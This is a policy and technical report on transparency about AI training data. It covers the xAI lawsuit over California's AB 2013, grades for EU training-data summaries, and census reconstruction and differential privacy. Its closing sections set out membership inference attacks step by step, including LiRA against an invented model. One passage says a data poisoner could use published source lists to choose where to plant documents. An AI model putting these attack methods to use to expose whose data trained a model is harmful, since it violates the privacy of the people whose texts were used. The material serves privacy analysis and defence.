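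Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, found that xAI had not identified its secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that he criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Having to describe a secret in order to protect it is difficult for a company, but courts can limit who sees such evidence, and xAI could have offered more than general statements about the industry.

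xAI also argued that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak about how it builds its models. The outcome of that claim depends heavily on which test the court applies. xAI wanted strict scrutiny, under which the state must show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. California wanted a less demanding test for factual statements about products. Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied an intermediate test, known as *Central Hudson*, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial government interest without being more extensive than necessary.

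xAI doubted that the information would be of any value to consumers. In extracts from the order published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Bernal replied that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make a useful evaluation of it. That is a low bar, since a few expert readers would be enough to clear it.

xAI argued that the law is too vague about what developers must disclose. According to AI Law Wiki's *xAI v Bonta California AI Transparency Ruling 2026*, Bernal rejected this claim partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" clearly and consistently in its own complaint. That reasoning addresses the objection to the word "dataset", but it doesn't settle how much a developer must write about each one.

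The ruling left open whether AB 2013 is constitutional. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that xAI had only failed to meet the demanding standard for emergency relief. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes Bernal as writing that the company had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on 18 November 2026. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and the law remained in force. Its decision will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, because Bernal has paused the main case until the appeal is over.

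A ruling by the same court nine days before the hearing suggests that it could conceivably let California require disclosure on some of AB 2013's twelve topics but not others. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

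xAI's main worry is competitors, and security has come up mostly as an argument for disclosure. The advocacy group behind CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* argues that removing certain kinds of training data is probably the best safeguard against models that help people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Without transparency, it adds, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done this. The point is a good one, but AB 2013 would not help much with it. A developer has to disclose whether and why it cleaned its data, and could answer that in a sentence without mentioning weapons.

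### How developers fill in the EU form

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin grades the EU summaries for transparency and usefulness. Blankvoort and colleagues devised the method by dividing the template into small pieces of information and writing 242 checks, such as whether the developer gives its name and, separately, its contact details. One evaluator scores each check 1, 0.5 or 0 and weights it by importance, and a second verifies the scores. The transparency grade combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness grade combines how easily readers can find and use the document with how well they can understand it.

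In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found only four summaries, plus a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled one. None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early December AIAL had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them.

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
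| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

Only six summaries earned an A or A+ for transparency, all from European developers much smaller than Google or OpenAI. A shortage of staff is unlikely to explain the difference, since the largest companies have far more people to fill in a form.

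This is partly because the grades favour developers with simple data. Blankvoort and colleagues skip checks that don't apply, so a developer that never scraped the web isn't marked down for having no list of domains. Bria AI, which makes image generators, reported training only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little information. Its summary for Bria 3.2 scored 87% for transparency and 95% for usefulness in the January assessment. A reader of that summary would learn that the company had licences, but not necessarily whose pictures it used. A high grade means that a developer completed the template well, but how much that reveals depends on the kind of data it used.

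The grades also can't establish that a summary is true, because the evaluators worked from published documents, not the training data. They counted optional fields as mandatory to reward developers who volunteered more, so a middling grade doesn't prove that a company broke the law.

Even so, the low grades reflect specific omissions. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly requires a list. Most developers mentioned Common Crawl without specifying the edition, so readers couldn't look up the pages. Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, so site owners may be unable to block them.

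Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which does not make clear whether it used them for the model in question. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material. Blankvoort and colleagues think a more structured template would help, because developers answer so differently that their summaries are hard to compare.

Many summaries were also hard to find. The evaluators found some almost by accident, and OpenAI had put its own on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. AIAL's December list of 46 models without a summary included 14 from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI.

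That list is preliminary, and some of the gaps may be lawful. The EU rules let one summary cover several models if its contents would be the same for each, and a modified model may need a summary only of the data used to modify it. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the evaluators could not tell whether Sol was a variant of Luna or a separate model that needed its own summary.

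Legal risk may explain more of the difference between large and small developers than the difficulty of filling in the form does. A company that trained on openly licensed text risks little by naming its sources, but one that scraped millions of sites might give each site's owner a reason to sue, as Shen and colleagues warned. NVIDIA got better grades than most other large companies, though still well below those of Pleias and Apertus.

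### Enforcement since August 2026

Shen and colleagues argue that a disclosure law needs a clearly responsible agency, enough resources for it to act, and penalties proportionate to the violation. The EU has the agency, the AI Office within the Commission, and serious penalties. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines. The maximum fine for a missing or inadequate summary is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

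According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that regulators had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Some of these companies had not published a training data summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. A company that doesn't answer can expect a second request and then a fine.

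Developers have published more summaries since enforcement began. The evaluators found 39 in early August and 80 in early December. In August MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary, but Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have since published summaries too. Judging by the largest developers' grades, quality has not improved as much. AIAL reports that the AI Office is still investigating compliance.

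Closing the enforcement gap requires checking what companies publish as well as getting them to publish it. Shen and colleagues cite US food labels as a warning. In 1994 regulators found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet they later stopped checking labels by random sampling. Training data is harder to check than vitamin content. The AI Office can verify whether a developer filled in the template correctly, but the Commission's notice rules out checking whether the developer used any particular work, so companies have more reason to worry about leaving a field empty than about giving an incomplete answer.

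The summary is therefore of limited help to a publisher that needs to know whether its own articles were used, even when regulators enforce it. The publisher Like Company sued Google in Hungary over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles, and the Hungarian court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), written by an adviser to that court, found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained its models on the articles. It concluded that the questions about training were hypothetical and advised the court not to accept them. A list of scraped domains might have supplied the missing evidence, if the publisher's site had been large enough to appear on it.

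Szpunar did consider the questions about the chatbot's answers admissible, because Gemini had presumably retrieved the articles when users asked about them. The EU template does not require developers to disclose material that a model retrieves to answer a user, unless the model also learns from it.

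## When published totals reveal individual records: lessons from official statistics

A training data summary consists largely of totals, such as the number of documents from each website, about records that the developer keeps private. Statistical agencies have also long published totals about confidential records. US law forbids the Census Bureau from publishing anything that identifies a person, so its staff have studied how much an outsider can recover from a table.

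### Four ways to protect a table

Suppose a census counts 53 people in two neighbouring blocks.

| | Under 18 | 18 to 64 | 65 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 3 | 14 | 1 | 18 |
| Block B | 6 | 20 | 9 | 35 |
| Both | 9 | 34 | 10 | 53 |

Block A has one resident aged 65 or over, and the neighbours probably know who it is. If the agency also published older residents' marital status by block, it would reveal that person's answer.

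Coarsening means publishing less detail. Here the agency could merge the two older age groups.

| | Under 18 | 18 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| Block B | 6 | 29 | 35 |
| Both | 9 | 44 | 53 |

The older resident is now one of 15 adults, but the table is no use for planning services for older people. Rounding is another form of coarsening. *Legacy Techniques and Current Research in Disclosure Avoidance* (McKenna and Haubach, 2019) describes one scheme in which the Bureau replaces any dollar amount from 1 to 7 with 4 and rounds amounts from 8 to 999 to the nearest 10.

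Suppression means leaving out figures that could expose someone. The agency might hide every count below 3.

| | Under 18 | 18 to 64 | 65 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 3 | 14 | hidden | 18 |
| Block B | 6 | 20 | 9 | 35 |
| Both | 9 | 34 | 10 | 53 |

Anyone can recover the hidden count by subtraction, either along the row (18 − 3 − 14 = 1) or down the column (10 − 9 = 1). To prevent this, the agency has to hide other cells too, which statisticians call complementary suppression. For example, it could hide both blocks' counts for the two older age groups. A reader could then work out only that Block A has between 0 and 10 residents aged 65 or over, but the agency would have removed four of the six block counts to protect one. For its American Community Survey, a large household survey, the Bureau chose to suppress whole tables instead, according to McKenna and Haubach.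 *The Impact of De-Identification on Single-Year-of-Age Counts in the U.S. Census* (2023) points out that much of the data agencies suppress in small blocks would be about minorities.

In swapping, the agency exchanges records between places before counting them. If the older resident of Block A lives alone, the agency could exchange that household's record with that of a 40-year-old who lives alone in Block B.

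| | Under 18 | 18 to 64 | 65 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 3 | 15 | 0 | 18 |
| Block B | 6 | 19 | 10 | 35 |
| Both | 9 | 34 | 10 | 53 |

All the totals are still correct, but four of the block counts are wrong, and readers can't tell which. The Bureau relied mainly on swapping for the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses.

Noise infusion changes the published figures by random amounts.

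| | Under 18 | 18 to 64 | 65 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 4 | 12 | 3 | 17 |
| Block B | 5 | 21 | 9 | 36 |
| Both | 10 | 33 | 10 | 54 |

A reader can't tell whether Block A has three older residents, one or none. The figures also no longer add up, since 4 + 12 + 3 is 19, not 17. However, the agency can publish the rule it used to draw the random numbers without the numbers themselves, so users know how large the errors are likely to be.

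### Why too many accurate answers allow reconstruction

Statistical agencies long assumed that totals were safer to publish than individual records. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that totals can reveal individual records if an agency answers too many questions too accurately.

Suppose an agency holds a secret value *d*ᵢ for each of *n* people, equal to 1 if person *i* has some illness and 0 otherwise. An attacker can ask how many people in any group *S* are ill. The true answer is the sum of *d*ᵢ over *S*, and the agency's answer is off by at most *E*. If the agency answers for every possible group, the attacker can look for a list of *n* zeros and ones that fits all the answers to within *E*. Any such list is wrong about at most 4*E* people.

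The proof compares the attacker's list with the real database. Both give counts within *E* of each answer, so their counts of ill people in any group differ by at most 2*E*. One such group is the people whom the list wrongly marks as ill. All of them are ill according to the list and none are according to the database, so there can be at most 2*E* of them. By the same reasoning, the list wrongly marks at most 2*E* people as healthy. With 1,000 people and answers that are off by up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 people right.

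Nobody could ask about every group, because even 1,000 people can form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different groups. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that about *n*(log *n*)² randomly chosen groups are enough to recover nearly all the records if the errors are much smaller than √*n*. For a million people, √*n* is 1,000, so an agency that answered questions about that many groups would need errors of roughly 1,000 to prevent reconstruction.

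The theorem alone doesn't show that a real census is vulnerable, because an agency publishes fixed tables and doesn't answer whatever an attacker asks. Still, according to McKenna and Haubach, the Bureau published at least 5.4 billion independent statistics about 308 million people after the 2010 census, or more than 17 per person.

### The simulated attack on the 2010 census

In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider could reconstruct individual records from the published tables. All of them had worked for the Census Bureau as employees or contractors. The Bureau had released individual records for only a 10% sample of people, and the locations it gave each had at least 100,000 residents. But it also published tables for single blocks, some with one resident, and protected them only by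 swapping records and adding them up into totals.

Reconstructing the record of a block's only resident is easy. For one such block in Yankton, South Dakota, separate tables show that the resident is white, that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and that he is not Hispanic. Combining the tables gives a full record that no single table contains. For larger blocks, Abowd and colleagues treated each published count as an equation and used optimisation software to find a set of records that satisfied all the equations. They used only 34 of the 180 sets of tables.

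An attacker also needs to know whether a different set of records would fit the same tables. For each block, Abowd and colleagues calculated the largest possible difference between any two sets of records that fit the tables. The difference was zero in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, so an attacker using only public data can be certain of having reconstructed every record in those blocks perfectly.

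The "perfect" reconstruction has two limits. It gives exact ages only up to 21 and age ranges after that. It also recovers the records as they stood after swapping, although about 96% of those still matched a real response from the same block.

Each extra table helps the attacker. With 32 sets of tables, Abowd and colleagues could be certain of the records of 83 million people, and two more sets let them be certain of another 14 million. A review that assessed those two sets only by themselves could easily have missed this added risk.

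The reconstructed records contain no names, but an attacker could add them by matching each record's block, sex and age to a list of names and addresses. The attacker would then learn each person's race and ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues tried this with marketing data from around 2010. They could make a guess for 166 million people and were right about 68 million (41%).

Critics, including Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, argued that this was no better than chance. The national figures gave their argument some support, because someone who ignored the reconstruction and assumed that everyone belonged to the most common racial and ethnic group in their block would have been right 46% of the time.

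Abowd and colleagues reply that the national average hides the people the attack harms. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents described themselves as white in 2020. Anyone could guess that a particular resident is white, and the guess would be just as good if she had never filled in the census form. Like Jarmin and colleagues, they count something as a breach only if the attacker could not have learned it without that person's record.

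They then looked at 3.4 million people who stood out. Each differed in race or ethnicity from the most common group in their block, was the only person there of their sex and age group, and lived in a block whose tables fitted only one set of records. An attacker with accurate names, addresses and ages could guess the race and ethnicity of 2.4 million of them and be right 95% of the time. Always guessing the block's most common group would be right less than 3% of the time. With the marketing data, the attacker could guess for only about 590,000 of them, but just as accurately.

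Krishnamurty Muralidhar and Josep Domingo-Ferrer objected that reconstruction is harder than it sounds and isn't the same as identifying someone. The calculation of how far solutions can differ largely resolves the first objection, at least for the 97 million people. On the second, the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) found no known case of anyone outside the Bureau identifying a person from swapped census tables. It also noted that outsiders, unlike the Bureau, could not check their guesses against the confidential responses.

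The attack therefore shows that the tables exposed people, but not that anyone exploited this. Many people wouldn't mind a stranger learning their race, but Abowd and colleagues chose race and ethnicity as an illustration. They suggest that a similar attack could reveal that a child is adopted or that a household has more people than its lease allows.

### Differential privacy and the 2020 census

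Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change what an agency publishes. A randomised method *M* satisfies it with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for any two databases *D* and *D′* that differ by one person's record, and for any set *R* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *R*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *R*].

If ε is 0, the results can't depend on the data. If ε is 1, including someone's record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely, so an attacker who thought there was a 50% chance that a person was in the data could become at most 73% sure after seeing the results.

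The values of ε add up across releases. If an agency publishes one table with ε = 0.5 and another with ε = 1, the two together satisfy the definition with ε = 1.5. The agency can therefore limit the accumulated risk by setting a maximum total ε for everything it will publish and dividing it among its tables. The mathematics doesn't determine what that maximum should be. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, argues that Bureau staff long presented the choice of ε as technical when it was a policy decision about acceptable risk.

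To protect a count, an agency can add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and makes large values exponentially less likely than small ones. The distribution's scale, which is also the average size of the error, should be Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person can change the count. Adding someone to a population count changes it by 1, so with ε = 1 the average error is one person, and about 5% of errors exceed three people. Errors of this size are negligible for a state but could badly distort the count for a block with five residents.

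For the 2020 census, the Bureau used a variant of differential privacy with noise from a normal distribution. Its software then adjusted the noisy figures to make them non-negative whole numbers that added up from blocks to states. The Bureau added no noise to the state population totals, which determine how many seats each state gets in Congress.

Abowd and colleagues compared this system with stronger and weaker swapping by applying each to the 2010 data and repeating the attack. The table gives the results for the 3.4 million people who stood out, assuming the attacker has accurate names, addresses and ages.

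| Protection | People the attacker could guess about | Guesses that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping as used in 2010 | 2.4 million | 95% |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 3.2 million | 97% |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 2.0 million | 78% |
| 2020 system | 0.7 million | 22% |

Under the 2020 system, the attacker was about as accurate as someone guessing at random in proportion to the groups living in the block (20%). Swapping half of all homes protected people much less than the 2020 system did and made most statistics far less accurate. The 1980 census's suppression rules would have removed up to 88% of the block tables that states need to draw voting districts.

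The 2020 system introduced errors, especially in the data for small places. Abowd and colleagues' comparison suggests how uneven these errors were. In blocks with at least 1,000 people, 77% of the records the system produced matched a real response, compared with only 8% in blocks with fewer than 10 people.

Some of the published results were impossible. According to the National Academies, some blocks had residents but no occupied homes, and others had an average household of less than one person. This happened because the software added noise to the population and housing figures separately. The Bureau also cut the number of block-level tables in its main demographic file from 73 to 36, and released the file in May 2023, more than three years after census day. The equivalent file from 2010 took less than 18 months. The National Academies blamed the delay mainly on the Bureau's late decision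 to adopt an untested method without a backup plan. Better planning would not have removed the errors in small blocks.

### The 2026 ban on noise

In June 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau planned to use noise again in the 2030 census. According to its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*, staff had compared ten methods, including suppression, rounding and three kinds of swapping, and chose differentially private noise for block populations. The Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, overruled this plan a year later.

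The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order dated 4 June, bans noise infusion in all statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It makes coarsening the preferred method and allows suppression only as a last resort. The order took effect immediately and without public comment, according to the Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026).

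The department's stated reason was accuracy. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says noise had raised concerns that the statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. According to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, a department spokesperson said "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence, but did not respond to a request for examples.

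Another argument for the ban, which Hart reports from an August meeting with the Bureau's leaders, is that users can see coarsening and suppression and allow for them. This is a good argument against swapping, which leaves no visible trace, but a weaker one against differential privacy, because the agency can publish the size of the likely errors. Coarsening also makes figures less precise, since a count rounded to the nearest 10 can be off by 5.

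The Bureau interprets the ban broadly, to include swapping and the use of synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) as the final protection for published statistics. It still allows probabilistic rounding, in which chance decides whether a 13 becomes a 10 or a 15, for products outside the 2030 census if a review committee approves. The Bureau was already weighing random rounding against suppression when it planned the 1980 census (U.S. Census Bureau, *Suppression vs. Random Rounding Disclosure-Avoidance Alternatives*, 1978).

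The Bureau's leaders said in August that they would not discontinue any products because of the order, according to Hart. But the Bureau acknowledges that its new methods can reduce the detail it publishes, especially about small areas and groups. John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, who led the move to differential privacy, told NPR that most political mapmakers would probably find the resulting data for 2030 unusable.

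Counties could also lose detail. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 residents, and reports that the one-year results of the American Community Survey are delayed indefinitely. Detailed figures on hiring and earnings by industry and place also depend on noise, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *A New Threat to Economic Data*. The Census Bureau will keep using noise in those figures for now because its agreements with about a dozen states require it.

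On 1 September the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) wrote that the order gave no details on how the ban would be implemented. The Bureau plans to release sample data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to finish changing the American Community Survey by 2029.

In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the privacy researcher Desfontaines predicts that future releases will be either very unsafe or useless compared with past ones. This is too sweeping, since the Census Bureau already protects most of its economic indicators by suppression and expects no change to them. But the warning seems justified for detailed population tables. Agencies have generally combined coarsening with other methods, as PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer* notes. The 2010 block tables already grouped most adults into age ranges, yet Abowd and colleagues could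 still reconstruct the records of 97 million people. Without noise or swapping, the Bureau will have to coarsen those tables much further.

### Protecting a table of training sources

The order doesn't apply to AI developers, so they can still choose any of these methods. The EU template already uses coarsening by putting 2 billion and 9 trillion tokens in the same range. Its 3% threshold for naming public datasets works much like suppression.

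Suppressing a figure can fail in a table of training data, as it can in a census. Suppose Heron's developer publishes figures for everything except the patient forum: 700 billion tokens of web pages, 120 billion of code, 98 billion from news archives and 80 billion from books, out of a total of 1 trillion. A reader can subtract and find that 2 billion tokens are missing, though not where they came from. The developer could avoid this by combining the forum with the books and reporting 82 billion tokens of "books and other text".

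Exact figures become riskier when a developer updates them. Suppose a developer reports 20,000,000 forum posts one year and 19,999,963 the next because it deleted one member's posts at her request. Anyone who knows about the request can work out that she had written 37 posts on a forum for patients.

Swapping documents between sources would prevent this, but it would defeat the purpose of the table, because rights holders want to know where the documents came from. Adding noise is more promising. If a website contributed 12 million documents to a corpus, and no author wrote more than 5,000 of the documents in the whole corpus, then removing one author can change the counts by at most 5,000 in total, so Δ = 5,000. With ε = 1, the developer would add Laplace noise with a scale of Δ/ε = 5,000 to the website's count. The average error would be 5,000, or about 0.04% of the count, and 95% of errors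 would be smaller than 15,000, or about 0.12%.

The developer can add separate noise of the same scale to every count in the table, and the whole table will satisfy differential privacy with ε = 1. The published figures might look like this:

| Source | Actual documents | Published figure | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large website | 12,000,000 | 12,003,100 | 0.04% |
| Blogging site | 200,000 | 196,400 | 2.5% |
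| Support group | 4,000 | −1,900 | 125% |

The noise hardly changes the large website's figure but heavily distorts the support group's, which has more than a one in five chance of being negative when published. The noise must be large enough to hide one prolific author, whatever the size of the source, and in a group with 4,000 posts, one such author could have written all of them. The developer could instead combine small sources into a single row.

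The developer could also reduce the noise by counting at most 100 documents per author, which would lower the noise scale to 100, or 2.5% of the support group's count. But the count for the large website could then be much too low if a few authors wrote most of it. Any such limit also requires the developer to know who wrote what, which is often difficult to determine for web pages.

Protecting single documents would be much easier, because removing one document changes the count by 1, so the scale would be 1. But this would give little protection to someone who had written hundreds of posts.

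Adding noise to a count protects the count but not the name of the source beside it. If a row names a novelist's personal website, readers learn that the developer used the novelist's work, however inaccurate the count is. The developer should therefore name only sources that have many authors or that it is willing to reveal. Adding noise to the table also does not stop the model itself from exposing its training data. Preventing that requires other methods, such as adding noise during training.

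The comparison with the census fails when the attacker is a poisoner. Differential privacy suits a census agency because the agency wants to hide individual answers while publishing accurate facts about whole populations, such as the number of people in California. A poisoner, however, may want to know which large websites a developer uses, which is a fact about the whole corpus. The noise that protects individual authors would not hide this, because a poisoner deciding where to plant documents could use a noisy count of 12,003,100 just as well as the true one. Hiding it with noise would take errors of millions of documents, which would make the table useless to auditors as well. Leaving out the website's name would hide it better, but rights holders would lose the same information.

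## Membership inference: when knowing the sources exposes a person

Published averages can reveal whether a particular person's record was used to compute them. Geneticists demonstrated this in 2008, and computer scientists later adapted the idea to machine learning models. A model is also a kind of summary of its training data, and it tends to behave slightly differently on records it trained on. A disclosure about the sources can help someone detect that difference, but it can also directly reveal whose records were used.

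### An early attack on genetic averages

In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (2008), Homer, Szelinger and colleagues used positions in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. A person carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant, so its frequency in that person is 0%, 50% or 100%. In a group, the frequency can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Many disease studies published these group frequencies, partly to keep participants' individual data private.

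An attacker who has someone's DNA profile compares it with the group's frequencies and with those of a reference population of similar ancestry. For each position *j*, the attacker calculates

*D*ⱼ = |*Y*ⱼ − *P*ⱼ| − |*Y*ⱼ − *M*ⱼ|,

where *Y* is the variant's frequency in the person, *P* its frequency in the reference population and *M* its frequency in the group. *D* is positive if the person is closer to the group than to the population.

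Suppose the variant's frequency is 40% both in the population and among 999 members of a group, and the thousandth member has two copies. That member raises the group's frequency to 40.06%, so *D* is 0.0006. Chance differences between groups of this size are typically about 18 times as large, so one position reveals almost nothing. But over many positions, the chance differences tend to cancel out, while the member consistently shifts the group's frequencies towards their own profile. The attacker therefore averages *D* over tens or hundreds of thousands of positions and tests whether the result is clearly above zero.

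Homer and colleagues tested the method by mixing DNA from known people. In every mixture of more than 40 people, they identified all the members, including those who contributed only about 0.2% of the DNA, with no false positives. Their simulations suggested that the method would also work for groups of 1,000. They inferred that the frequencies published by disease studies would expose participants in the same way, though they did not attack a published study.

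Besides the averages, the attacker needed the person's profile and a well-matched reference population. If the reference population had different ancestry, *D* would partly measure ancestry instead of membership. A study that described its participants' origins would therefore make the attack easier.

### How an attack on a model works

A language model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts the text, token by token, and training lowers the loss on the training texts. The simplest attack guesses that a text was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. This works poorly because some texts, such as a forum's standard welcome message, are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them.

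Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, dealt with this by comparing the target model with reference models, which the attacker trains and whose training data the attacker therefore knows. Their Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, could be used to test whether a forum post was in the corpus of Heron, the invented language model, as follows:

1. Collect text that resembles Heron's training data.
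2. Train many reference models on random parts of it, including the post in the data for half of them.
3. Measure every reference model's loss on the post. Fit one normal curve to the losses of the models that trained on it and another to the losses of those that did not.
4. Measure Heron's own loss on the post, and calculate how much more likely that loss is under the first curve than under the second.
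5. Guess that the post was in the corpus if this ratio exceeds a chosen threshold.

If ℓ is Heron's loss, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each curve, the ratio is

Λ = *p*(ℓ | μ_in, σ_in) / *p*(ℓ | μ_out, σ_out).

Suppose the losses average 2.9 for reference models that trained on the post and 3.1 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. A loss of 2.95 from Heron is then about 2.7 times as likely if Heron trained on the post as if it didn't. For the welcome message, the two averages might be 1.20 and 1.21. Heron's loss of 1.20 on the message would be far lower than its loss on the post, but Λ would be almost exactly 1, so the loss would give almost no evidence of whether Heron trained on the message.

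Training new models for every text takes a lot of compute. Carlini and colleagues also tested a version in which none of the reference models train on the text in question, so the attacker can reuse the same models for any number of texts. This version was only slightly less effective.

### Measuring an attack's success

An attack's true positive rate is the share of members that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Lowering the threshold for Λ raises both. The ROC curve plots the first against the second at every threshold, and the area under it, the AUC, summarises the attack in a single number. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

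Carlini and colleagues argue that averages like this can hide the people an attack harms. They compare two attacks with the same average accuracy. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, and the other is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Only the first is dangerous, because it is certain about a few people. Abowd and colleagues made a similar argument in reply to critics of their census attack.

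The simple loss attack has the opposite problem. Against an image classifier, it was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which it rates as the most likely members. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. At that rate, LiRA found 8.4% of the members in an image dataset, while the loss attack found practically none. Against a small language model, LiRA found only 1.4%.

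### What knowledge of the data adds

With a list of Heron's sources, an attacker would know where to find similar text for the reference models. Early experiments with small models give some idea of how much worse an attacker would do without it.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced reference models to this field, calling them shadow models. They trained another model, rather than fitting curves, to distinguish the shadow models' outputs on their training records from their outputs on other records. One target was a model that Google's commercial service had trained to sort 10,000 shoppers into 100 types based on which of 600 products each had bought.

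They tried this attack with shadow models trained on different kinds of data. An attacker who knew only how popular each product was could invent shoppers by picking each product at random with a probability that matched its popularity. An attacker who knew nothing about the shoppers could make up records and keep changing them until the target model classified them confidently.

| What the attacker had | Flagged records that were members | Members that the attack flagged |
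|---|---|---|
| Real records of other shoppers | 93.5% | 99.4% |
| Only the popularity of each product | 79.5% | 99.1% |
| Only the format of the records | 89.6% | 52.6% |

Half of the tested records were members, so these figures imply that the attacker was right about roughly 73% of records with no knowledge of the shoppers, 87% with the popularity figures and 96% with real records. Publishing the popularity figures would have added about 14 percentage points to the attacker's accuracy. In another experiment, with records of places people had visited, replacing 20% of the attacker's data with random values weakened the attack but didn't ruin it. The share of flags that were correct fell from 67.8% to 61.3%.

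The target model's own faults mattered more. The shopping model classified 99.9% of its training records correctly but only 65.6% of new ones, a sign that it had overfitted, or learned the training examples too closely. Shokri and colleagues also attacked an income-prediction model that was about equally accurate on training records and new ones. Only 50.3% of the records they flagged as training data actually were, about the same as guessing.

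*MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that matching the attacker's images to the target's hardly helped. Its attack on one image classifier was right 96.0% of the time with matching images and 95.8% with photographs of places from another dataset. In a separate test, images collected from the web worked as well as matching ones. *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) also concluded that an attacker doesn't need matching data. But the classifiers in *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR* were extremely overfitted. Those trained on the same 100 kinds of image classified all their training images correctly but only about a third of new ones. Better data could hardly improve an attack that was already 96% accurate.

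A match is likely to matter when the signal is weaker. He, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* that a record may be typical of the attacker's sample but unusual in the wider population. The reference models then give a misleading estimate of how hard the record is to predict. But the attacker doesn't need the training records themselves, since Carlini and colleagues report that LiRA worked just as well when the reference models' data came from the same population as the target's but did not overlap with it. A list of sources could therefore be nearly as useful to such an attacker as the corpus.

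### Attacks on language models

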